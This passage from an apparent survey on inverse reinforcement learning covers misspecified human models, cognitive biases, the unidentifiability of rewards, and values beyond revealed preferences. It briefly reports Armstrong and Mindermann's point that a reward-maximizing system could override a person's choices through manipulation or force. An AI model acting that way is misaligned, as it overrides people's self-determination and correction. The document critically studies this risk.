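People's departures from optimal choice can be systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A softmax model could predict this person's smoking accurately, but anyone using it to infer their preferences would conclude that they prefer to smoke. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) cites a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences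 between human demonstrations and those generated from the standard models.

### One record, several kinds of person

The exercising person's record fits several accounts of how they decide. Keep the reward for resting at zero, and let $q$ be the probability that the person thinks exercise will make them fit the next day. Because a day of rest erases fitness, a fit day is worth $\log(0.8/0.4) = 0.693$ more than an unfit one, whatever $q$ and the discount are. Exercise brings that gain with probability $q$ and a day's delay, which gives

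$$r(s,\text{exercise}) = \log\frac{\pi(\text{exercise} \mid s)}{\pi(\text{rest} \mid s)} - 0.693\,\gamma q.$$

With correct beliefs, $q$ is 1, and the formula gives the first three rows of the table. In the other rows the discount is 0.9.

| Assumed person | Reward for exercising, unfit | Reward for exercising, fit |
|---|---|---|
| Discount 0 | $-1.386$ | $+0.405$ |
| Discount 0.5 | $-1.733$ | $+0.059$ |
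| Discount 0.9 | $-2.010$ | $-0.218$ |
| Believes exercise works half the time | $-1.698$ | $+0.094$ |
| Plans only for today and tomorrow | $-1.852$ | $-0.060$ |
| Halves the weight of everything after today, without foreseeing it | $-1.769$ | $+0.023$ |
| Tends to repeat yesterday's action | $-0.308$ | $-0.308$ |

Every row reproduces exercise on 20% of unfit days and 60% of fit days. As before, an impatient person appears to like exercising when fit, while a patient person appears to put up with it. This ambiguity is in addition to the one from potential shaping, because all the rows use the same normalization.

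The false belief has the same effect as impatience, since only the product $\gamma q$ enters the formula. A patient person who doubts that exercise works behaves exactly like a person with correct beliefs and a discount of 0.45. We could distinguish them by telling both that exercise always works. The model predicts that the doubter would then exercise on 71% of fit days and 29% of unfit ones, while the impatient person, who already knew this, would not change.

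The person in the sixth row discounts inconsistently. They expect to exercise on 69% of future fit days, because the effort and its benefits both still lie in the future, but when those days come they exercise on 60% of them.

The last row represents habit by a reference policy, as in coherent soft imitation learning. From habit alone, this person would repeat yesterday's action 71% of the time. They dislike exercise equally on all days, and they exercise more when fit only because they exercised the day before. The state in this example records only yesterday's action, so we can't distinguish habit from a taste for exercising when fit.

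### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out which wrong assumptions about how the person decides are harmless, given unlimited data. They counted an assumption as harmless if the recovered reward has the same best policies as the true one or, under a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

They compared three assumptions about the expert. The first is that the expert always takes the best action. The second, Boltzmann rationality, applies the softmax to ordinary Q-values, which are computed as if the expert will take the best action on every later step. The third is the softmax choice model used so far, in which the Q-values come from the soft Bellman equations.

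| Assumed model | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best action | None | None; the ranking is undetermined even without errors |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if every action has some probability and the best actions are the likeliest | The wrong amount of randomness |
| Softmax choice model | The wrong amount of randomness, and others with no simple description | The wrong amount of randomness |

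The condition that every action has a nonzero probability matters little in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that it should be possible to drop this condition for many reasonable algorithms.

Boltzmann rationality tolerates more because it requires only that the most likely action be the best one. This condition can fail under the softmax choice model. Suppose one action leads to a single outcome worth 1, and another leads to a choice between two outcomes worth 0.5 each. With no discounting, the second action has a soft value of $0.5 + \log 2 = 1.19$, so the agent takes it more often even though it earns less reward.

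None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount or wrong dynamics. The result covers any model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, so a more realistic model with an ordinary discount would probably have the same weakness. The result for the discount, which analysts often choose rather arbitrarily, surprised Skalse and Abate. They presumed that if the assumed discount and dynamics were nearly right, the recovered reward would rank policies in nearly the right order.

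### How much damage a small error can do

Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this presumption fails in the worst case. They measured the error in the recovered reward with a STARC distance, where 1 means that two rewards rank policies in opposite order and 0.5 means that they are roughly unrelated. If the assumed discount differs at all from the true one, the distance can reach 0.5 for some rewards.

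Their explanation uses three states, which we can picture as work, a shop and home. A person may go straight home from work or stop at the shop first. If we add $0.9x$ to the reward for going to the shop and subtract $x$ from the reward for the trip home from there, the changes cancel at a discount of 0.9, so the person's behaviour stays the same. At a discount of 0.89, they raise the total discounted reward for going home via the shop by $0.01x$. If $x$ is 100, that is one unit of reward, which may be enough to reverse the choice.

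The example works only because the added rewards are very large compared with the difference in value between the options. If the reward for resting is fixed at zero, moving the discount from 0.90 to 0.89 changes the exercising person's rewards by only 0.007. Fixing resting at zero excludes rewards with large parts that cancel out. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of rewards might avoid their result, but the true reward must then be in the restricted set.

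Wrong assumptions about the dynamics cause similar trouble when the reward depends on where a move ends. In the paper's grid example, the person moves on a slippery board, where an attempt to go right is equally likely to end directly to the right, up and right, or down and right. Going right earns an average of 1 if each outcome has a reward of 1, but also if landing directly to the right has a reward of $-1$ and landing on either diagonal has a reward of 2. An analyst who wrongly believes that moves never slip would calculate that going right earns 1 under the first reward and $-1$ under the second.

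They also prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward is safe against small errors in the policy. For example, an option worth 0.01 is chosen over an option worth zero 50.25% of the time, and one worth $-0.01$ is chosen 49.75% of the time. The two rewards rank the options in opposite orders, but separating the rates by two standard errors takes about 40,000 choices. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't help, since a reward can be large overall while the part that affects the ranking is tiny.

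Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they too begin with a negative result. They measure error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, which is zero when the two agree. When actions are continuous, they can construct, for any record and any assumed model, a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose reward the method gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

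The construction changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the record. If one recorded steering angle is 0.61, the imaginary person strongly favours 0.61 but not the angles next to it. Such a narrow change hardly affects the divergence, yet the method has only the recorded actions to fit. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider such a person unlikely to exist.

Their positive result assumes that the log probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters $\theta$. Roughly, an action that loses appeal as a parameter rises must not regain it as the parameter rises further. The expected squared error of the estimate $\tilde\theta$ then satisfies

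$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the real and assumed policies, and $c$ measures the strength of the curvature. Better human models therefore lower the limit on the reward error. The assumption can fail even in simple navigation problems, as Hong and colleagues show with an example of their own.

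For a wrong discount $\tilde\gamma$ in place of the person's $\gamma^*$, they bound the divergence by

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in size. If the analyst uses the exercising person's rewards with a discount of 0.89 instead of 0.9, this limit is about 7.3. The actual divergence is about 0.00001. The bound correctly predicts that small errors do little harm, but its size tells an analyst nothing useful.

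Their experiments fit the optimistic view, because small errors in the human model led to small errors in the recovered reward throughout. In three grid worlds, simulated people chose between a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a more distant goal of unknown value, with lava on the way. Some underestimated the 30% chance of slipping, and others were too short-sighted. In a lunar-lander game, the simulated pilots misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

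Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing the lunar-lander game and trained a cloned policy on their flights. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal flying toward the cloned policy, the reward error fell smoothly.

But in all of these tests, the only unknown in the reward was a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine that number, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward. Their results are compatible, and they differ mostly because the analyst knows more about the form of the reward beforehand in one case than in the other. An analyst who has to estimate a whole table of rewards for a person can expect less protection against a wrong model of how that person decides than the lunar lander test suggests.

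An error about the person's options can distort the recovered reward more than an error about their discount. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who effectively couldn't evaluate the cheaper of two packages. A robot that doesn't know this will infer that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice looks to the robot like the worst possible one under the true reward, so the robot moves strongly toward the opposite reward. In the exercise example, if the gym is closed on half of all unfit days, the person exercises on 40% of the unfit days when they can. Their log-odds of exercising on those days are $-0.41$, instead of the $-1.39$ calculated from all unfit days.

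### Writing the bias into the model

If the analyst knows what kind of mistake a person makes, they can include it in the model. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ days away is worth $1/(1+kd)$ of its immediate value. With $k = 1$, \$110 tomorrow is worth \$55 today, so a person takes \$100 now instead. Thirty days earlier, the \$110 is worth \$3.44 and the \$100 is worth \$3.23, so the person prefers to wait for the \$110. Exponential discounting, the standard model, never produces this reversal.

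A *naive* hyperbolic discounter doesn't anticipate the reversal, while a *sophisticated* one does and plans around it. In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she would have gone to a closer branch of the shop. Her path makes sense if she preferred the café and didn't foresee the temptation. Beth, who has similar preferences but does foresee it, takes a longer route that avoids the doughnuts.

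The method considers many possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs, type and strength of discounting, and amount of random error. It weights each by how likely they would be to take the observed path. In one set of three outings, the person ended up with doughnuts twice and at the café once. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café, whereas a model without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. That probability is barely better than even, and it depends on how much random error the analyst considers plausible beforehand.

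A person's beliefs add more possible explanations for their choices. If Beth takes a detour and a noodle shop near her route is closed, she may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. The higher the probability the model assigns to her believing the shop was open, the more it attributes her detour to a taste for noodles.

Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to judge explanations of paths like these. After seeing the person choose the café twice, the judges rated yielding to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. The model therefore explains behaviour in a way that people find natural. The experiment doesn't show that the inferred preferences are correct, because nobody actually made the choices.

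A bias can even make the reward easier to infer. Suppose a gamble costs 1 and wins 10% of the time. Someone with accurate beliefs who cares only about the average gain refuses it whether the prize is worth 2 or 5 to them, so an analyst can't tell from the refusal which value is right. An optimist who puts the chance of winning at 30% refuses if the prize is worth 2 and accepts if it is worth 5, so an analyst who knows about the optimism can tell. An analyst who wrongly assumes the optimist's beliefs are accurate would conclude from an acceptance that the prize is worth more than 10.

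In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) found that irrationality sometimes helped inference and sometimes hindered it when the method had the correct model of the person. The method did much worse when it assumed everyone was Boltzmann-rational, and this loss was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one grid world, the person planned at most four steps ahead, so they went to a small nearby reward and never considered a larger, more distant one. Under the Boltzmann assumption, the same path implied that the nearby reward could not be much smaller than the distant one.

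### Learning the bias from data

An analyst who doesn't know a person's bias might try to learn it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but an analyst who explains the behaviour by hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

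Shah and colleagues represent the person's planning by a neural network whose structure imitates value iteration. It takes the dynamics and a reward as inputs and returns a policy. No amount of data can settle both the planning and the reward without further assumptions, so they assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then add one of two conditions:

- The analyst knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. The network first learns how the person plans in those tasks. With the network fixed, the method then searches for the rewards that best explain the behaviour in the others.
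- The person is close to optimal. The method learns the planning and the rewards together but keeps the planning near the best possible.

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people in a navigation task, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, people who were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and people who could see only nearby rewards. Learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But replacing an exact planner with a neural network reduced accuracy by far more than learning improved it, even when the method was given some of the rewards. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, methods would have to fall somewhere between learning everything and assuming a known bias. Better networks may have reduced this loss of accuracy since 2019, but the methods still need either tasks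 with known rewards or near-optimal behaviour.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) offers such a middle ground. The analyst chooses which unknowns to fix in advance and which to estimate. For instance, they can fix the reward and estimate how flexible a doctor's decisions are or how biased the doctor's beliefs are. In the exercise example, suppose the analyst knew that, apart from later consequences, a fit person likes exercise and rest equally. The reward of zero then requires $\gamma q = 0.585$. With a discount of 0.9, the person must think exercise works 65% of the time.

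### Demonstrators who fall short

A different approach avoids describing the mistakes and only limits their size. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine records from several people, none of whom needs to act optimally. For each person $k$, someone declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far their average reward falls below the best achievable. The method keeps every reward $r$ for which some function $v$ of the state satisfies

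$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] \ \text{ for all } s,a, \qquad (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[v(s_0)] - \bar r_k \le \epsilon_k \ \text{ for all } k.$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the person's discounted average reward under $r$. The first condition makes $v$ at least the value of the best policy, so the second keeps each person within their declared limit. All the conditions are linear, and the method can check them without finding a policy for each reward, so it avoids the inner loop without assuming softmax choices.

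Each new person can rule out more rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that this must happen if the new person's limit is below $\alpha/n$, where $n$ is the number of state-action pairs already in the records and $\alpha$ is the share of discounted time the new person spends on pairs not in the records. With 50 recorded pairs and a share of 20%, the limit has to be below 0.004. The method scales the rewards to sum to 1 over all pairs, so this limit is less strict than it looks.

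The method can recover rewards that make the best policy optimal even when nobody in the records comes close to that policy, if their behaviour is varied enough. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods, by contrast, keep a fixed error however tight their own guarantee becomes. They report that their method outperforms such baselines in grid worlds and in fine-tuning language models.

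The declared limits are the method's weak point. If one is too strict, the method may discard the true reward, and if they are too loose, it rules out few rewards. A constant reward also satisfies every condition, as it does with an expert who never errs, so Kim and colleagues add further steps to choose an informative reward. They measure success by checking whether the best policy is optimal under the recovered reward. A constant reward would also pass this test, so a good score doesn't establish what the demonstrators were trying to do.

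### Where the shortcuts still work

Comparing many models of a person is more practical when fitting each one takes less computation. With a policy-first method such as GenPQR, changing the discount requires new regressions but no new classifier or search for a policy. An analyst can easily produce the first three rows of the exercise table for a much larger problem and report how much the reward depends on the discount.

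The shortcut takes the person's later choices from the record, which is valid if people correctly predict what they will do. If the person in the sixth row foresaw that they would keep halving the weight of the future, their expected choices would match the record, and a few linear equations would give a reward of 0.025 for exercising when fit, almost the same as for the naive version. But the naive person plans around imagined choices that are not in the record and depend on the unknown reward. A method has to recompute those choices for each reward guess, which brings back the inner loop. The same is true for the person who plans only for today and tomorrow, though each computation is short.

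False beliefs require a different change. The record still contains the person's later choices, but its next states come from the real world, not the one the person imagines, so the analyst needs to replace those states with ones predicted by a model of the person's beliefs.

Other shortcuts depend more heavily on the softmax form. IQ-Learn and GLADIUS build the log-sum-exp into the quantity they optimize, and the loop-free diffusion method uses the softmax rule to turn slopes of the log policy into slopes of the Q-values. Changing one setting can't make any of these three methods model a naive hyperbolic discounter. Expert resets don't need a softmax model but are mainly useful for imitation. An analyst with a fast planner, like the one for Google Maps, can keep the inner loop and try other models of the traveller.

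Speed also doesn't help choose among the rows of the exercise table, which fit the record equally well. Asking about the person's plans might distinguish some of them. For example, a naive discounter expects to exercise more often than they will, while a discounter who foresees the problem does not.

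## Whether the recovered reward can be read as the person's values

Every account of the exercising person so far has assumed a way of deciding, such as softmax choice with a discount of 0.9 or a tendency to repeat yesterday's action. The reward describes what the person values only if that assumption is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) conclude in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who assumes nothing about how a person decides can learn nothing about that person's reward, even from a complete record of behaviour.

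### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns. One is the reward $R$. The other is the planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy and includes all the person's foresight and biases. A pair $(p,R)$ fits the policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. To set aside any shortage of data, they suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy and the dynamics. They then prove that

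$$\text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every reward } R, \text{ there is a planner } p \text{ with } p(R) = \pi.$$

To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Every reward is therefore consistent with the record until the analyst restricts the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three degenerate pairs, for a person who always takes the same action in a given state:

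- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward
- a reward of $-1$ for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the smallest immediate reward.

The exercising person's choices are partly random, but similar constructions work for them.

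| Assumed planner | Exercise, unfit | Rest, unfit | Exercise, fit | Rest, fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax choice, discount 0.9 | $-2.01$ | $0$ | $-0.22$ | $0$ |
| Softmax choice, only today counts | $-1.61$ | $-0.22$ | $-0.51$ | $-0.92$ |
| Softmax choice, discount 0.9, with the sign of every reward reversed | $2.01$ | $0$ | $0.22$ | $0$ |
| Fixed habit that ignores the reward | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |

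All four rows reproduce the person's behaviour. The second row is the log policy. In the third, the person loves exercise, especially when unfit, but plans as if every reward had the opposite sign.

Watching the person in other environments can separate rewards that differ by potential shaping, but not the first row from the third, because the two sign reversals cancel in every environment.

This matters because the candidate rewards can lead to different advice. Suppose a helper must choose A or B for someone, and each option could be worth anything from $-1$ to 1 to that person. If the helper always chooses A, the loss could be as large as 2 compared with choosing B. Flipping a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other rule guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to extend this result to whole policies. They show that for any policy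 the helper follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

1. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits the person's behaviour.
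2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward, which produces the policy.
3. Add a few more instructions that turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "follow this policy whatever the reward" and a reward of zero.

If the added instructions have length $c$, a degenerate pair is at most $c$ longer than the simplest pair of all. Reversing both signs also takes only a short instruction, so $(-p,-R)$ is about as simple as $(p,R)$.

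The argument assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the true pair, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude it. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If running time counts as well, the planner that ignores the reward still takes no longer than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but admit mixtures that explain behavior in some states by habit and in the rest by a reward for doing what the person does.

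The proof leaves open whether the true pair is equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't, because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of the best one. It would have to give the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple account of human rationality without finding one.

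These arguments are weaker than the proof. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program for it might work by applying the true planner to the true reward. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a difference of ten bits makes the true pair 1,024 times as likely as a degenerate one. A table of behaviour doesn't show whether human brains contain anything like a separate planner and reward.

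The reversed pair is harder to dismiss on grounds of simplicity. A program that looks for the lowest total in a table of penalties is as short as one that looks for the highest total in a table of rewards, so simplicity doesn't determine whether the numbers represent what the person wants or wants to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at the reasoning behind a choice. In their example, Alice holds a poker hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent Bob is playing confidently. She calls. She may want money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence to mean he has the better hand. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. An observer who could see from her algorithm whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner would know which reward she has. If Alice is human, the observer would first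 have to work out which brain activity represents the cards, Bob and winning.

### Mistakes in a complete record

Christiano makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an analyst with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The analyst only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version of the problem wide open, because the table doesn't show which actions are mistakes.

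Suppose a physician misses one tumour in ten when reading scans. A perfect model of the physician would miss the same tumours. To outperform the physician, a system has to treat the misses as errors and the other readings as evidence of the physician's aim. Christiano calls the model of errors "the main affair" because predicting the physician more accurately only leads to closer imitation.

In this example, later biopsies could show which readings were wrong. Christiano accepts that a simple error model works in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have much wider consequences. He also thinks progress in cognitive science may show that the question of what the human brain optimizes was never well defined. If there is a principled answer, he suspects it is something like reproductive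 success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's values.

How a system models a person's mistakes also affects how much control it takes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system maximizing the reward of someone who plans badly could increase that reward by overriding the person's choices, through manipulation or even force. Their framework has no term for self-determination, so the override counts as an improvement. If the recovered reward were wrong, the system would also "correct" choices that weren't mistakes.

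### What choices show about a person

Economists faced the same problem much earlier. In the revealed-preference approach, for which Armstrong and Mindermann cite Samuelson (1948), an analyst assumes that people choose rationally and derives their preferences from their choices. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts this with classical models of utility, in which a preference has content of its own, such as a desire for pleasure, and choice follows from it. In revealed-preference theory, the preference ordering is just a formal way to represent choices.

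Under the second interpretation, "the person prefers rest" only restates the record. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes theorems showing that any preference ordering that obeys certain axioms can be represented by a utility function. The function exists because the preferences are consistent, whatever the person's reasons for them. A problem arises when an analyst treats a preference derived in this formal sense as a motive or a measure of well-being.

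Choices also depend on beliefs. Someone who eats a poisonous mushroom believing it is edible has not shown a preference for poison. Choices can also depend on things that seem plainly irrelevant. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Judging by the payments alone, these people might like prices that resemble their social security numbers. We call the effect a mistake because we assume that nobody has such a preference.

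In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objected to economists using a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, their welfare, their view of what they ought to do and what they actually choose (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). He thought that anyone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

Sen's main example contrasts sympathy with commitment. As *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) recounts, someone who is made ill by news of torture feels sympathy, and would feel better if the torture stopped. Someone who feels no worse off, but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, has a commitment. Sen writes that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". If a campaigner gives up her free weekends to oppose torture, a reward recovered from her choices will rate campaigning above rest. A system that tried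 to improve her welfare by maximizing this reward would fill more of her weekends with campaigning.

The table separates four things that people might mean by "values".

| Person | Chooses | Feels like doing | Would endorse on reflection | Is better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker who wishes to quit | Smoking | Smoking | Not smoking | Not smoking |
| Campaigner with no free weekends | Campaigning | Resting | Campaigning | Perhaps resting |
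| Patient who grew up without medical care | Going untreated | Going untreated | Going untreated | Getting treatment |

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the first column. If the smoker accepts 90% of the cigarettes on offer, and we ignore later consequences, the softmax model assigns smoking a reward $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ higher than refusing. That difference may be a fair measure of the craving, but it doesn't show that the smoker would rather not have the craving.

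According to its abstract, Sen's *Rational Fools* proposes a richer structure for this kind of case, including metarankings, or rankings of preference rankings. The smoker ranks smoking above abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite ranking. The smoker may sometimes act on that preference, for example by throwing the packet away at night. The record then contains two conflicting choices, and the analyst has to decide whether the night choice or the morning one better represents the smoker's values.

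If nobody ever offered the patient care, they may have stopped wanting it. Careful reflection might not change their mind, because it starts from the same low expectations. To say that treatment would be better for them, we need a view of welfare that is not based on their choices or their own judgement of those choices.

### What people assume about one another

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a reward can still be inferred from the data using a few *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply. One such assumption, that people usually favour what they want, excludes the reversed row in the exercise table. But it leaves the other softmax rows, and it doesn't determine the person's discount, beliefs or habits. Each of those needs a further assumption or another source of evidence.

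People seem to be good at inferring each other's aims, and they often agree, as the judges in Evans and colleagues' experiment did when they explained Alice's and Beth's routes. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. This agreement makes it more plausible that a modest set of assumptions would be enough to infer someone's aims, but it doesn't make those assumptions easy to write down. People can recognize a familiar face without being able to program a computer to do it, and judging someone's rationality may be similar.

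Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers. A method that imitates human judgement would therefore have to use the judgement of particular people at a particular time.

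Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more principled assumption, *resource rationality*, which explains apparent errors as a sensible use of limited time and computation. Habit, for example, saves people from planning each action afresh. They argue that this assumption may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise, because it implies which errors to expect. The assumption also gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought.

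Resource rationality excludes the reversed planner, which would spend as much effort as a good planner to get a worse result. The log policy is harder to exclude. A person with the log policy as their reward needs no foresight, so their planning takes little effort and is very good when judged by that reward. To exclude it, an analyst needs a further assumption about which rewards are plausible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention priors on the complexity of what a person represents, which might help, but the choice of prior is again a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this whole approach extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that explaining biases as optimal for our ancestors' environment treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

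### Questions, corrections and off switches

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows how an analyst can combine recorded demonstrations with comparisons, physical corrections, instructions and other signals. The analyst treats each signal as a choice $c$ from a set of options and works out the robot behaviour $\psi(c)$ that each option stands for. Under the softmax choice model, the person then chooses $c$ with probability proportional to $\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For example, pressing a robot's off switch is a choice between the robot stopping where it is and carrying on. If carrying on has a reward 3 units lower and $\beta$ is 1, the person presses the switch with probability 95%.

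What a person could have said matters as much as what they said when a robot infers what they want. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues account for the other things the person could have said, so the robot can infer that it should still move. They also note that people praise or punish a robot according to what they expected of it, so a system that treats praise as the reward itself will misinterpret the praise.

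Such evidence can supply what demonstrations leave out. The two normalizations for the exercising person differ on whether resting is as pleasant on a fit day as on an unfit one. Suppose we ask the person whether they would rather rest on a fit day or an unfit one, ignoring later consequences. With $\beta = 1$, the reward that sets resting to zero predicts that they pick the fit day half the time, and the reward whose values sum to zero predicts 29%. About two dozen independent answers would put these predictions two standard errors apart, but repeated answers from one person to the same question wouldn't be independent. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations gave the most information at first, and comparisons became more useful once the robot had a rough estimate of what the person wanted.

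However, the formula gives the same probabilities if $r$ and $\beta$ both change sign. Adding more kinds of evidence doesn't rule out this reversed explanation unless we make the very reasonable assumption that $\beta$ is positive, which means that people tend to say and do what serves their aims.

A more practical difficulty is that different signals may reflect different things. Suppose the smoker accepts 90 of 100 cigarettes, then answers ten questions and says in nine of them that they would rather not smoke. If the method assumes one reward and the same $\beta$ for choices and answers, it treats the answers as ten more offers of a cigarette, nine of them refused. The estimated reward for smoking falls from 2.2 to 1.6, which measures neither the craving nor the wish to quit. A larger $\beta$ for the answers would lower the estimate further, but the right weight depends on whether the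 analyst wants to know what the smoker craves or what they endorse. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model of the person, a robot could infer a worse reward than a designer would write by hand.

### People who act in order to teach

People also behave differently when they want someone to learn from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, so if the person wants coffee, the robot tries to get coffee for the person rather than for itself. Only the person knows what the reward is, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

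In their example, the person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes that the person prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the demonstration to gain 4.1 later.

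Making one of each is the better demonstration when $51 > 92(1-\theta)$ and $51 > 92\theta$, that is, when $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. A person who cared only about the immediate reward would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour when they demonstrate a task.

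In a simulated navigation task with 500 different rewards, a demonstrator acting as an expert went straight to the point of highest reward and stayed there, while one acting as a teacher also visited other good areas. The robot learned from both by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The teaching demonstrations gave better results on all three measures, including the accuracy of the inferred reward. The robot learned best when it was set to expect a moderate amount of error in the demonstrations.

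The simulation used an artificial teacher programmed with knowledge of how the robot learned. The theory of the best joint strategy also assumes that the person and robot can coordinate perfectly beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. More importantly for the question of values, the game assumes that the person knows a fixed reward and acts to maximize it. A smoker who wants to quit might teach the robot to hide the cigarettes, which reveals more about what the smoker endorses than a record of smoking does. But a patient who expects no medical care would teach the robot not to offer any.

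### Standards in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences are the right target. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as health, beauty or honesty. A reward records the resulting trade-off but not the reasons for it, so it is a poor guide to what the person would endorse in a new situation.

A person may have no definite trade-off between some values for the method to recover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone deciding whether to emigrate, with a choice between severe risk of poverty in a democratic country and material security in a country without political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good, but a softmax model can only represent this as a tie or a slight preference. If the options were equally good, a small gift of money for emigrating should make emigration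 the better one, yet the person may find the choice just as hard with the gift.

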